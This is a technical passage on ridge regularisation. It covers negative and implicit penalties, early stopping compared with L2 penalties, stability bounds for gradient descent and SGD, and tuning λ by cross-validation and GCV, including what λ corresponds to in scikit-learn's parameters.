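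For some distributions, an extra example can raise the expected error even when λ is tuned. In a counterexample with two features, 98% of examples have the first feature equal to 1, the second equal to 0 and the label 1. The rest have the first feature equal to 0, the second equal to 1 and a label of +20 or −20 at random. With the best λ, the expected error is below 8.157 with one example and above 8.179 with two. A second example makes it more likely that the sample contains both kinds, and a single λ then has to suit both a noiseless feature and a very noisy one. The increase is tiny and the noise differs sharply between the two features, so the counterexample shows a limit of the theorem but gives little reason for concern in practice.

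### Weak directions act as a penalty

The best penalty was positive in all of these cases, but either the features had equal variance or the signal did not tend to lie in the high-variance directions. Real data often have a few high-variance directions that predict the label and many low-variance ones that don't.

The ridge solution can also be written as

ŵ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + nλI)⁻¹y,

where XXᵀ is the n × n matrix of inner products between training inputs. Split each input into a strong part and a weak part. The inner products then split into a strong and a weak contribution too. If the weak part consists of many independent directions whose variances add up to T, its squared length is close to T for every example, while the weak parts of two different examples are nearly orthogonal. The weak contribution is therefore close to T times the identity matrix, and

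XXᵀ + nλI ≈ (strong inner products) + (T + nλ)I.

The strong directions behave as if the penalty were λ + T/n. The weak directions supply T/n of it even when λ = 0.

Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020), in *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data*, prove that adding random features can have the same effect as a ridge penalty. If we add q columns of random numbers, each with variance nλ/q, the predictions of the minimum-norm solution converge, as q grows, to those of ridge regression on the original features with penalty λ. In a simulation with 64 examples and 50 features, where the best penalty was about 0.48, adding about 200 random columns nearly matched ridge regression with that penalty.

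Measurement noise in the features has the same effect. According to *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024), the best penalty to add is the usual optimum minus the amount the noise already supplies, so it can be zero or negative. Hastie and colleagues found a case where the best λ approaches zero even though the labels are noisy too. The labels depended on a few hidden variables, and each feature was a noisy measurement of those variables. With many features per example, the learner can average out the measurement noise to recover the hidden variables, and the same noise provides the shrinkage.

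### When the best penalty is negative

If the weak directions shrink the strong ones too much, a negative λ can cancel part of that shrinkage. Kobak and colleagues simulated 64 examples whose features all had variance 1.1 and pairwise covariance 0.1. Every feature had the same true weight, so the signal lay entirely in the one strong direction the features share. The signal variance was 10 and the noise variance was 1. The best penalty was positive with few features and became negative at about 600. With 1,000 features it was −150 on their scale, or about −2.3 on this report's scale.

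The approximation above explains this value reasonably well. The 999 weak directions have variance 1 each, so together they act as a penalty of 999/64, or about 15.6. The strong direction has variance 101, and the minimum-norm solution keeps about 87% of its true weight. Setting λ = −2.3 cancels 15% of the implicit penalty and raises the share kept to about 88%. By the same approximation, the shrinkage error falls from about 0.18 to 0.13, while the error from noise rises from about 0.08 to 0.10 because the weak directions fit more of the noise. Cancelling the whole implicit penalty would make the error from noise dominate. Overall, the test error of about 1.25 improves by about 0.02.

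Wu and Xu (2020), in *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ₂ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression*, determine the sign of the best penalty in the limit where d and n grow in proportion. When d exceeds n, the best λ is negative if the noise is low and the squared true weights tend to be larger in directions where the features vary more. If the squared weights tend to be smaller in those directions, the best λ is positive even without noise. The best λ is never negative when d is below n.

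Their formulas also show that the best penalty is negative only when there is little noise. Suppose a quarter of the features have variance 5, the rest have variance 1, and the squared weights are proportional to the variances. With twice as many features as examples and no noise, the best λ is about −0.1, which lowers the error by less than 3% compared with no penalty. The best λ becomes positive once the noise variance exceeds about 2% of the signal's variance. With ten times as many features as examples, that threshold rises to about 24%, because the low-variance features shrink the solution more.

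A negative optimum also depends on penalising every direction equally. Wu and Xu prove that, when the features and the signal share the same principal directions, the best weighted penalty on each direction is inversely proportional to the expected square of the true weight in that direction. With this penalty, the best overall strength is never negative, but the learner rarely knows the expected squares needed to set it.

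Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign overfitting in ridge regression*, give bounds for finite samples. Let P = λ + T/n be the total penalty on the k strong directions. Under conditions that keep the weak inner products close to a multiple of the identity, the excess error is at most a constant times

P² Σ w²/s + Σ′ sw² + σ²[k/n + Σ′ s²/(nP²)],

where Σ runs over the strong directions and Σ′ over the weak ones. λ appears only inside P, so what matters is how T/n compares with the largest weak eigenvalue:

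- If T/n is much smaller, the weak directions supply too little shrinkage, and λ should be about as large as that eigenvalue. Eigenvalues that fall as 1/j² are an example.
- If T/n is several times larger, any λ from zero to T/n gives the same bound up to constants.
- If T/n is larger still, a negative λ can reduce the shrinkage error without adding much noise.

In the simulation with 1,000 features, T/n was about 16 times the largest weak eigenvalue.

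Kobak and colleagues also used real data on the activity of 3,116 genes in the livers of 64 rats to predict ten clinical measurements. With 50 randomly chosen genes, the penalty with the lowest cross-validated error was clearly positive. With all the genes, the smallest penalty they tried was the best for five of the ten measurements and nearly as good as the best for four others. This test did not include negative penalties. In another experiment, they predicted the digit in handwritten images from 64 training examples and 2,000 random features, and the best penalty was about −1.25. That figure excludes 20 of the 100 training sets, whose smallest eigenvalues were low enough for the error to blow up at some of the negative penalties tested.

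Like double descent, the blow-up happens because the curvature gets close to zero in some direction. Within the span of the training inputs, the curvature along an eigenvector with eigenvalue s is s + λ, so it first reaches zero when −λ equals the smallest positive eigenvalue. *Beyond Negative-Ridge Endpoints* (2026) identifies this as the main obstacle to negative penalties, and proposes running gradient descent on the negatively penalised objective for a limited time instead of solving it exactly.

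### When the test distribution differs

*Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) studies the best penalty when training and test data come from different distributions. In the simple model above, the effect on the best λ depends on the kind of shift. If only the input distribution changes and the signal is evenly spread across directions, the best λ stays at σ²d/(nr²), because that value minimises the error in every direction and the shift changes only how much each direction contributes to the test error.

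Suppose instead that the true weights are c times as large in the test population as in training. With all eigenvalues equal to 1, the best λ is negative when c exceeds 1 + σ²d/(nr²). In the earlier example with 100 features and 10,000 examples, that threshold is 1.01, and if the weights are 5% larger in the test population, the best λ is about −0.04. So a negative penalty can help even with far more examples than features, but only if the learner has reason to expect a stronger relationship in the test population than in training.

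### Interpolation and the stability bound

None of these results contradicts the stability bound, which is only an upper limit on the gap. The gap can level off as λ approaches zero even though the bound goes to infinity, as in the earlier ridge example with 100 features. The theorem does not apply to negative λ, because its proof needs the penalty to add curvature.

A solution that fits noisy labels exactly has zero training error and a test error of at least σ², so the gap between the two is at least σ² however many examples there are. The expected gap equals on-average stability, so such a solution cannot be stable on average. Its excess error can still be small, because excess error compares the solution with the best possible predictor, whose test error is also σ². Low excess error therefore does not require stability, although stability and a good fit together guarantee it.

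Rangamani, Rosasco and Poggio (2020), in *For interpolating kernel machines*, study solutions with zero training error. They bound the expected change in loss on an example when it is left out of training, and this bound is smallest for the minimum-norm solution. For linear regression, the bound depends on the size of the labels and the smallest positive eigenvalue, but not on λ. With 1,000 independent features and labels of variance 1, its main term, ignoring an unspecified constant, is about 0.65 for 200 examples and about 340 for 900, so the bound also peaks near d = n.

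They tested the idea on noiseless data with 1,000 features and 200 examples, adding components to the minimum-norm solution that left every training prediction unchanged. Test error rose with the length of the added component. But a solution that minimises an upper bound need not have the lowest test error. The method is also limited when labels are noisy. The loss at a training example is zero before its removal, so the expected change equals the test error of the solution trained without it, which is at least the noise variance σ². Such a bound therefore cannot show that the excess error is below σ², and Tsigler and Bartlett's analysis of the eigenvalues is needed for that.

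## Can early stopping replace the penalty?

For smooth convex losses, early stopping can replace the penalty. Gradient descent that starts from zero and stops after T steps of size η has nearly the same guarantees as a penalty of strength λ = 1/(ηT). For non-smooth convex losses, this holds only if the steps are very small; with ordinary step sizes, gradient descent can overfit in high dimensions.

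### How far apart two runs can drift

Gradient descent repeats the update

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η∇Fₛ(wₜ), starting from w₀ = 0.

Suppose we run gradient descent on two training sets that differ in one example. At any point, the gradients of the two training losses differ by at most 2L/n, so in each step the exchanged example adds at most 2ηL/n to the distance between the runs. The distance could also grow because the same update rule, applied at two different points, might move them further apart.

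Smoothness rules this out. For a convex, β-smooth function f and any two points u and v,

⟨∇f(u) − ∇f(v), u − v⟩ ≥ ‖∇f(u) − ∇f(v)‖²/β.

After one step from each point, the squared distance is therefore at most

‖u − v‖² − η(2/β − η)‖∇f(u) − ∇f(v)‖²,

which is no larger than before if η ≤ 2/β. Only the exchanged example can then separate the runs. After T steps they are at most 2LηT/n apart, and the loss at any point differs by at most

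2L²ηT/n.

The argument comes from *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015), which applies it to stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a method that uses the gradient of one example per step. If SGD picks its examples at random, it picks the exchanged one with probability 1/n. When it does, the distance grows by at most 2ηL. The expected growth per step is again at most 2ηL/n, so the same bound holds on average over the algorithm's random choices.

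The proof assumes that the slope of the loss is bounded, which is not true of squared loss. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) removes this assumption with an averaged measure of stability, which it bounds using the training losses of the weights at each step.

### The matching λ

The penalty's stability bound is 2L²/(λn). When λ = 1/(ηT), this equals 2L²ηT/n, the bound for early stopping after T gradient steps of size η. For the signed loss −zw, the two methods also give the same weight at this λ. Each gradient step adds ηz̄, so T steps from zero give ηTz̄, which equals the penalised minimiser, z̄/λ.

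The cost in fit matches too. If η is at most 1/β, adding up the progress made in each step gives, for any fixed w*,

Fₛ(w_T) − Fₛ(w*) ≤ (‖w*‖² − ‖w_T − w*‖²)/(2ηT).

The corresponding inequality for the penalised solution has λ in place of 1/(ηT) and an extra −‖ŵ‖² inside the brackets. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) develops deterministic inequalities that connect gradient descent to explicit penalties in this way, and uses them to bound the test error of early-stopped solutions.

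For w* of norm at most B, the expected excess risk is therefore at most

B²/(2ηT) + 2L²ηT/n.

This is the simple bound for the penalty, λB²/2 + 2L²/(λn), with λ replaced by 1/(ηT). The best stopping time, ηT = B√n/(2L), again gives a guarantee of 2LB/√n. With 10,000 examples and L = B = 1, ηT should be 50. For logistic loss with κ = 1, 25 steps of size 2 are enough.

Returning the average of the weights over the run instead of the final weights roughly halves the stability bound, as Hardt and colleagues show for SGD. The fit term stays at B²/(2ηT). With the matching penalty λ = 2/(ηT), the total becomes λB²/4 + 2L²/(λn), which is the sharper of the two bounds for the penalty. Averaging therefore recovers the guarantee of √2·LB/√n, or 0.0141 in the example, where ηT is about 71.

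Using a penalty and early stopping together adds little. With a penalty, each sufficiently small step also shrinks the distance between the runs by a factor of 1 − ηλ, so the stability bound becomes

(2L²/(λn))·[1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵀ].

When ηT is much smaller than 1/λ, this bound is close to the one for stopping alone. When ηT is much larger, it is close to the one for the penalty alone, and further training does no harm.

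Early stopping and the L2 penalty can have the same guarantees but produce different weights. In *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) cite a result that limits this difference for every smooth convex problem. The ratio of the lengths of corresponding weight vectors lies between 0.585 and 3.415, and their directions differ by at most 45 degrees.

### Ridge regression and gradient flow

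For least squares, we can compare early stopping with the L2 penalty exactly. Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent as the steps shrink while the total time t = ηT stays fixed. With half the squared error as the training loss, the weight under gradient flow approaches its least-squares value at a rate proportional to s in a direction where XᵀX/n has eigenvalue s. At time t it has reached a fraction 1 − exp(−ts) of that value, whereas ridge regression keeps a fraction s/(s + λ). The table sets λ = 1/t.

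| s/λ = ts | Ridge, s/(s + λ) | Gradient flow, 1 − exp(−ts) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.095 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.393 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.632 |
| 1.8 | 0.643 | 0.835 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.99995 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 1.000 |

Both methods shrink weak directions heavily and strong ones lightly. Gradient flow at time t always keeps more of the weight than ridge regression with λ = 1/t, by a factor of at most 1.2985, which occurs near ts = 1.8. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani used this to bound the error in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (2018). Gradient flow has less shrinkage error than ridge regression in every direction, and its error from noise is at most 1.2985² times as large. Its expected squared error in the weights is therefore at most 1.6862 times that of ridge regression, for any features and any true weights. The same bound holds for predictions on the training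 inputs. For new inputs, they proved it only on average over true weights pointing in random directions.

The two methods are even closer when each uses its best setting. For true weights in a random direction, the lowest error of gradient flow is between 1 and 1.2147 times that of ridge regression. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 features, the ratio was 1.0036. With Gaussian weights and noise, ridge regression at its best λ has the lowest average error of any method, so early stopping can at most match it. *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) finds that the best λ can be nearly statistically efficient, while the best stopping time cannot.

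But the bound of 1.6862 only limits how much worse gradient flow can be than ridge regression. Ridge regression can be far worse than gradient flow when the signal lies in strong directions, because its shrinkage decreases slowly as s/λ grows. At s/λ = 10, ridge regression still removes 9% of the weight, whereas gradient flow removes 0.005%.

Suppose the eigenvalues are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, the noise variance is 1, and the true weight is 1 in the strongest direction and 0 in all others. With 10,000 examples, the lowest excess error on the training inputs is about 0.0008 for ridge regression and 0.0002 for gradient flow. Ridge regression needs a small λ to preserve the signal, but a small λ also fits noise in many weak directions. Gradient flow can stop at t = 6, when the strong direction has almost converged and most of the others have barely started. With a million examples, the ratio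 of ridge regression's error to gradient flow's grows from about 4 to about 8.

Wu and colleagues proved that this imbalance is general. Their result covers linear regression on new inputs, under assumptions that include a true linear relationship and features built from independent components. With a stopping time proportional to 1/λ, the excess risk of gradient descent is at most a modest constant times that of ridge regression. For some problems, the excess risk of ridge regression falls at a slower power of n than that of early-stopped gradient descent, even at the best λ, so the advantage of early stopping grows with the data.

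Momentum, which adds part of the previous step to each new one, changes the matching time. *The Implicit Regularization of Momentum Gradient Descent with Early Stopping* (Wang, Zhou and Fu, 2022) gives the new time as t = √(2/λ), with an error at most 1.54 times that of ridge regression. For λ = 0.02, momentum reduces the matching time from 50 to 10.

### Losses with corners

If the loss is not smooth, the same update can push two points apart. For example, with the loss |w| and a step size of 0.1, runs at 0.001 and −0.001 have slopes of +1 and −1, so they move to −0.099 and 0.099. The distance between them grows from 0.002 to 0.198.

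Convexity still limits the damage. The difference between the gradients at two points never has a negative inner product with the difference between the points, so a shared update adds at most (2Lη)² to the squared distance. Over T steps, these increases add up to a distance of at most 2Lη√T. Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, combined this with the effect of the exchanged example and showed that the two runs end at most

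4L(η√T + ηT/n)

apart. They also proved that the new term is unavoidable. Their example uses the loss max{0, the largest weight}, along with one training example that contributes a tiny linear term. Without that example, gradient descent can stay at zero. With it, the first step makes every weight slightly positive. Each later step then pushes down whichever weight is currently the largest, so the run moves by about η in a new direction every time. After T such steps it is about η√T from zero.

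A common choice for convex Lipschitz losses is η = B/(L√n) with T = n. The new term is then at least as large as the whole ball of permitted weights, so the stability bound is useless. A good guarantee needs ηT of order B√n/L to fit the data and η√T at most of order B/(L√n) for stability. Dividing the first by the second shows that √T must be at least of order n, and hence T at least of order n². With 10,000 examples and L = B = 1, Bassily and colleagues' choice gives 100 million steps of size 0.00000025. The total time ηT is 25, close to the value for smooth losses, so the correspondence with λ still holds, but only at this tiny step size.

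### Full-batch gradient descent against a single pass

Instability does not have to cause overfitting, and in Bassily and colleagues' example every minimiser has a low test loss. Amir, Koren and Livni (2021), in *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)*, made the instability harmful by combining it with the hidden coordinates of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. In their loss, small linear terms make gradient descent move only along coordinates that no training example reveals. Each step adds an error of size η in a new hidden coordinate. The training loss does not register these errors, but a fresh example reveals about half of them. The excess risk of full-batch gradient descent is then at least of order

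η√T + 1/(ηT),

up to a constant limit. To bring it down to ε, gradient descent needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ steps. One-pass SGD needs only 1/ε² steps, each using a single example. It avoids the problem because every example is fresh when SGD reaches it, so each step follows an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the test loss. The proven constants are small, since the lower bound for the first term is η√T/16 and never exceeds 1/48.

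Adding a penalty does not close the difference. Amir and colleagues analysed gradient descent on the penalised training loss, with step sizes 2/(λ(t + 1)) and an average that gives later weights more influence. For a non-smooth loss in more than 2ⁿ dimensions, its excess risk can be of order

1/(λ√T) + λ.

This again requires about 1/ε⁴ steps.

The result is consistent with the guarantee for regularised ERM, which concerns the exact minimiser. The term 1/(λ√T) comes from stopping before reaching it. With λ = 0.01, and ignoring constants, the term is 1 after 10,000 steps and 0.01 after 100 million. If λ stays fixed and T keeps growing, the term tends to zero and the usual guarantee applies again. A penalised run therefore fails from too few steps, while an unpenalised run can also fail from too many. Amir and colleagues left open whether some other gradient-based method could solve the penalised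 problem well enough in 1/ε² steps.

This lower bound does not apply to SVMs and other linear predictors whose weights lie in a ball, even when their loss has a corner, because uniform convergence holds for these predictors.

### Training for too long

The term ηT/n in the upper bound suggests that long training eventually causes overfitting, however small the steps. In the signed-loss example with fair signs, the expected gap is indeed ηT/n, but the weight also grows without limit. If each step ends by projecting the weights onto a ball, which moves them back to the nearest point in it, the gap stays below about 1/√n.

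For projected gradient descent, Amir and colleagues could show harm from long training only when ηT was exponentially large in n. Burla and Livni reduced this to a polynomial. For ηT above √n, they constructed a non-smooth loss in 6n dimensions for which the excess risk is at least of order

√(ηT/n^1.5)

with probability at least 1/2. The table compares this with the upper bound for n = 10,000. It omits constants, caps values at 1 and assumes steps small enough to make η√T negligible.

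| ηT | Matching λ | Lower bound, √(ηT/n^1.5) | Upper bound, ηT/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 0.00001 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 1 | 1 |

Early stopping is therefore necessary in the worst case, though how quickly the risk rises between √n and n^1.5 remains an open question. At ηT = 10,000, the lower bound is ten times the bound Burla and Livni proved for ERM at the matching λ. Their construction does not cover smooth losses.

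### A second pass over the data

In practice, SGD usually goes through the training set many times. For smooth losses, the theory of Hardt and colleagues permits this. With the best step size for each T, their bound on excess risk is

(LB/√n)·√((n + 2T)/T).

With 10,000 examples and L = B = 1, this bound is 0.0173 after one pass and 0.0145 after ten, and it approaches 0.0141 as the number of passes grows. The classical single-pass analysis gives 0.01, but it does not apply once SGD reuses an example. If the step size instead stays at 0.01, the stability bound for averaged weights rises by 0.01 with each pass, so any overfitting is gradual.

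For losses with corners, overfitting can be abrupt. Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025), in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proved that with η of order 1/√n, SGD can go from the optimal excess risk after one pass to a constant excess risk after two. From the end of the second pass, and for up to n passes, the worst-case excess risk is of order

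1/(ηT) + η√T,

the same as for full-batch gradient descent. After one pass, the weights can contain a record of the whole training set, and in the constructed loss this record steers the second pass towards a solution that overfits. Reshuffling the examples between passes does not help. The construction needs a number of dimensions proportional to n, and the failure occurs with probability at least 1/2.

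Smaller steps reduce the damage slowly. The best fixed step size for T steps is of order T^(−3/4), which gives an excess risk of order T^(−1/4). With 10,000 examples, and ignoring constants, the excess risk is 0.08 after two passes and 0.03 after 100. Only after 10,000 passes does it return to 0.01, the level that one pass reaches with larger steps.

Stability cannot explain why the first pass works so well. Vansover-Hager and colleagues show that after one pass, the training loss can exceed its minimum by order η√n, a constant at the usual step size, even though the test loss is nearly optimal. They leave open what happens during the second pass, what the exact rate is for smooth losses, and whether linear predictors can overfit this quickly.

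Even for squared loss, neither one-pass SGD nor full-batch gradient descent is always better. In one-pass SGD, the step size η acts as the penalty, with λ corresponding to about 1/(ηn), up to a logarithmic factor. Wu and colleagues show that when the eigenvalues of the feature covariance fall quickly and without sudden drops, gradient descent with a well-chosen stopping time has at most a constant factor more excess risk than SGD, and can have much less. They also construct regression problems with other eigenvalue patterns in which the excess risk of SGD falls at a faster power of n than that of gradient descent, even when gradient descent stops at the best possible time.

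## How is the strength chosen on real data, and where does that go wrong?

People usually choose λ by validation. They fit the model at many strengths and keep the one with the lowest error on examples left out of the fit. This works well on independent examples, but it can fail when examples depend on each other or when the number of examples is close to the number of features. Also, a guarantee proved for one fixed λ no longer applies when λ is tuned on the data.

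The theoretical values of λ are hard to use directly because they depend on quantities the learner rarely knows. The worst-case rule, λ = 2L/(B√n), requires B and L, while the average-case rule for ridge regression requires the noise variance and the length of the true weight vector. The two rules can also give very different values, such as 4.2 and 0.01 in the earlier example.

### The usual procedure

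The first step is to divide each feature by its standard deviation, because the effect of a given λ depends on the units of the features. The standard deviations should be computed only from the examples used in the fit. Otherwise, the left-out examples influence the fit.

The intercept normally stays unpenalised, because a penalty would pull predictions towards an arbitrary zero. Bousquet and Elisseeff's SVM bound omits the intercept, and with hinge loss the intercept can jump when the classes are nearly tied. Squared loss does not have this problem, because with centred features the intercept is the average label, so changing one label by Y moves it by only Y/n.

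The next step is to choose a grid of candidate strengths, usefully a logarithmic one because the worst-case guarantee depends on the ratio between the chosen λ and the best one. For example, *Possession-Level Player Impact in the Pre-Play-by-Play NBA Era* (2026) fits ridge regression to basketball data with 101 values between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10¹⁰, each about 1.6 times the one before. Some value on this grid is within a factor of 1.26 of any target in that range, which weakens the guarantee by less than 3%. The R package glmnet starts from a large value computed from the data and works down. According to *Variable Selection Using Relative Importance Rankings* (2025), its smallest value is by default a hundredth of the largest if there are more features than examples, and a ten-thousandth otherwise. A logarithmic grid cannot include a penalty that is zero or negative, even if that would be best.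 If the selected value is at either end of the grid, the grid should be extended.

The most common way to score a strength λ is k-fold cross-validation, which *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) defines for ridge regression. The learner divides the examples into k parts, called folds. For each λ, it fits the model k times, each time leaving out a different fold and measuring the squared error on that fold, and then averages the k errors. It picks the λ with the lowest average and refits on all the examples. With five folds and 101 strengths, this takes 505 fits and a final refit.

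Leave-one-out validation is cross-validation with n folds of one example each. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (2026) uses it to tune ridge regression for stock returns and calls it the most direct form of cross-validation. Most models must be fitted n times for each strength, but for ridge regression the leave-one-out identity gives all n errors from one fit.

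Stein's unbiased risk estimate (SURE) estimates the risk without holding out any examples. For ridge regression, it equals, up to a constant, the average squared training error plus 2σ²d(λ)/n, the in-sample gap derived earlier. *Mathematics of Data Science* notes that SURE often varies less than cross-validation but requires stronger assumptions, including Gaussian noise. SURE also needs the noise variance σ², one of the unknowns that made the theoretical λ hard to use.

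### Generalised cross-validation

Leave-one-out validation divides each training residual by 1 − hᵢ, where hᵢ is the example's leverage. Generalised cross-validation (GCV), which dates from the late 1970s, replaces each leverage with the average leverage d(λ)/n:

GCV(λ) = (average squared training error) / (1 − d(λ)/n)².

Here λ again multiplies half the squared norm, and the training loss is half the squared error. The earlier case had 1,000 examples and 100 features whose eigenvalues all equal 1. At λ = 1 the effective dimension is 50, so GCV raises the training error by 11%. At λ = 0.01 the effective dimension is 99 and the increase is 23%. The weaker penalty therefore gets a lower GCV score only if it reduces the training error enough to offset the larger correction. GCV and leave-one-out validation agree exactly when every example has the same leverage.

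Shinkyu (2026), in *Uniform Consistency of Generalized Cross-Validation for Ridge Regression*, proved that GCV approaches the true test error as n and d grow in proportion, if their ratio does not approach 1. The true relationship can be slightly nonlinear, as long as the nonlinear part shrinks as the data grow. The result also covers zero and some negative penalties. The GCV formula gives 0/0 when λ = 0 and there are more features than examples, so Shinkyu uses its limit as λ approaches zero.

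The convergence is uniform, meaning that the largest error e in GCV over the whole range of λ shrinks to zero. This makes tuning safe. The test error of the chosen λ is at most its GCV score plus e. That score is no higher than the GCV score of the λ with the lowest test error, which is at most that lowest test error plus e. The test error of the chosen λ is therefore at most 2e above the lowest in the range.

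### How close validation gets to the best λ

Shinkyu also ran simulations with only 100 examples and between 10 and 4,000 features. The features were slightly correlated, the signal had variance 10 and the noise had variance 1. The table gives the average squared test error over 100 repetitions when the true relationship was linear. The "best λ" column uses the test examples to choose λ, so we shouldn't expect any practical method to match it.

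| Features | Best λ | GCV | Leave-one-out | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.098 | 1.118 | 1.118 | 1.122 |
| 50 | 1.348 | 1.367 | 1.366 | 1.999 |
| 90 | 1.395 | 1.414 | 1.414 | 11.666 |
| 110 | 1.394 | 1.528 | 1.496 | 11.046 |
| 200 | 1.340 | 1.364 | 1.365 | 2.091 |
| 1,000 | 1.182 | 1.192 | 1.193 | 1.193 |
| 4,000 | 1.116 | 1.118 | 1.118 | 1.129 |

Except at 110 features, tuning gives an error at most about 0.025 above that of the best λ. This is much less than the error in any one score, since an average of 100 squared errors of this size typically misses its expected value by about 0.15. But most of that error is the same at neighbouring values of λ, so it hardly affects which value scores lowest. The increase from tuning still matters when the model is already good. With 10 features, it raises the excess over the noise variance from 0.098 to 0.118, about a fifth.

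At 110 features, GCV adds 0.134 to the test error and leave-one-out validation adds 0.102. The average λ selected by GCV was 0.92, close to the average best value of 0.95, so GCV probably worked well in most runs and very badly in a few. The candidates included zero, where the test error averages 11. Selecting zero in one run out of 100 would raise the average error by about 0.1, so it is sensible to remove candidates near zero when n is close to d.

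The results were similar when Shinkyu added a nonlinear term to the true relationship. With 2,000 features and one such term, the best λ averaged slightly above zero, with a test error of 1.396, and GCV's choice averaged slightly below zero, with a test error of 1.403. Choosing the wrong sign did little harm because the error barely changes with λ in that range.

### Examples that depend on each other

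These ways of choosing λ assume that the examples are independent. Suppose a data set has 100 features and 1,000 rows, made up of 500 independent examples that each appear twice. If the noise variance is 1, the fit without a penalty has an average training error of about 0.8. Each row has a leverage of about 0.1, so leave-one-out validation estimates a test error of 0.8/0.9², or 0.99. The true test error is about 1.25. Leaving out one row keeps its copy in the training data, so the estimate leaves out much of the overfitting and favours too small a λ.

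The same thing happens in a milder form with repeated measurements of one person or successive days in a time series. *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples* (2024) finds that ordinary GCV misjudges test error on correlated examples. It derives a corrected version, CorrGCV, which is the only estimator it compares that predicts test error accurately enough to find the best λ. A simpler remedy is to keep related examples in the same fold. In the duplicated data, leaving out both copies together gives the correct estimate of 1.25. The basketball study splits stretches of play at random, so its scores could be too optimistic if results within a game are correlated.

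That study also notes that its main model weights each stretch of play by the number of possessions, but its cross-validation does not. The λ chosen by cross-validation is therefore best for a slightly different problem, and the study uses it only to check another formula.

### What tuning does to the guarantee

The stability theorem applies to a learner that uses the same λ on every training set. If the learner chooses λ from the data, replacing one example can change λ and make the weights jump. In the signed-loss example, the minimiser is the weight z̄/λ. With n = 10,000 and z̄ = 0.02, this weight is 1 at λ = 0.02 and 2 at λ = 0.01. Replacing an example at fixed λ moves the weight by at most 0.02, but switching between these two values of λ moves it by about 1.

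One solution is to prove the bound for all K candidates at once. If each candidate's bound fails with probability at most δ/K, the probability that any of them fails is at most δ. The learner can then pick any candidate after seeing the data. In the high-probability bounds, this replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(K/δ). For K = 101 and δ = 0.01, the logarithm doubles from 4.6 to 9.2. The candidates must be fixed before seeing the data, which rules out a grid that starts from a value computed from the data, as glmnet's does.

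Bousquet and Elisseeff's bound similarly loosens when the SVM's margin, the score at which the clipped loss reaches zero, is chosen after training. To hold for all margins up to some maximum, the bound multiplies the stability constant by e ≈ 2.72 and adds a term that grows extremely slowly as the margin shrinks. For a margin of one hundredth of the maximum and δ = 0.01, the added term raises the factor √ln(1/δ) from 2.1 to 4.0.

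Held-out data give a better guarantee. Suppose the learner trains K models on one part of the data and compares them on m other examples, with a loss between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to each model with failure probability δ/K, shows that with probability at least 1 − δ the chosen model's test loss exceeds its held-out loss by at most

√(ln(K/δ)/(2m)).

With m = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the earlier figure of 0.048 for one model rises to 0.068 for 101 models and 0.096 for a million. Trying more values of λ therefore raises the figure only slowly. Avetisyan and colleagues apply the same argument to a grid of weight vectors. Unlike the one-dimensional grid for λ, that grid grows exponentially with the number of weights, so the logarithm of its size is proportional to that number.

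The lowest of K held-out losses still tends to underestimate the chosen candidate's loss on new data, because that candidate scored best partly by luck. An unbiased estimate requires separate examples that were not used to make the choice. The basketball study sets aside 20% of its data for this before cross-validation.

This argument does not apply directly to k-fold cross-validation, because the training sets overlap and the final model, refitted on all the data, is never tested on a held-out fold. For a fixed λ, Bousquet and Elisseeff bound how far the test loss can exceed the leave-one-out loss, but this bound is barely tighter than the one for training loss. In the earlier case with 10,000 examples, the allowed difference falls only from 3.060 to 3.055. Shinkyu's simulations show that validation can do much better than this bound guarantees.

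### What C and alpha mean in software

The documentation of scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression*, part of a widely used Python library, gives the L2-penalised objective as

(1/n) Σ (logistic loss) + (alpha/(2n))‖w‖²,

so λ = alpha/n. Older code uses C = 1/alpha, which gives λ = 1/(Cn). Version 1.10 deprecates C, and the developers plan to remove it in version 1.14. Both parameters equal 1 by default, so users who set neither still get a penalty.

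As with the SVM, a fixed C keeps the stability bound at 2CL², or 2L²/alpha, for any number of examples. The table compares the default with the worst-case rule for L = B = 1.

| n | λ at alpha = 1 | Stability bound | alpha for λ = 2/√n | Stability bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 2 | 63 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 2 | 200 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 2 | 2,000 | 0.001 |

Scaled features make the bound at the default setting even larger. With 100 features of variance 1, the squared norm of an input averages 100, so L² is at least 100 and the bound is at least 200.

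scikit-learn's *Ridge* minimises the summed squared error plus alpha‖w‖². With half the squared error as the loss, λ is again alpha/n, while with the full squared error it is 2·alpha/n. The bound on how much leaving examples out can raise the average squared error becomes a factor of (1 + κ²/alpha)². With κ = 1 and the default alpha = 1, this factor is 4 for any n. The same name hides a difference of two between the models, since *Ridge* has no ½ in its penalty and its documentation equates alpha with 1/(2C). In a discussion on GitHub, scikit-learn's developers considered making the parameters uniform across linear models.

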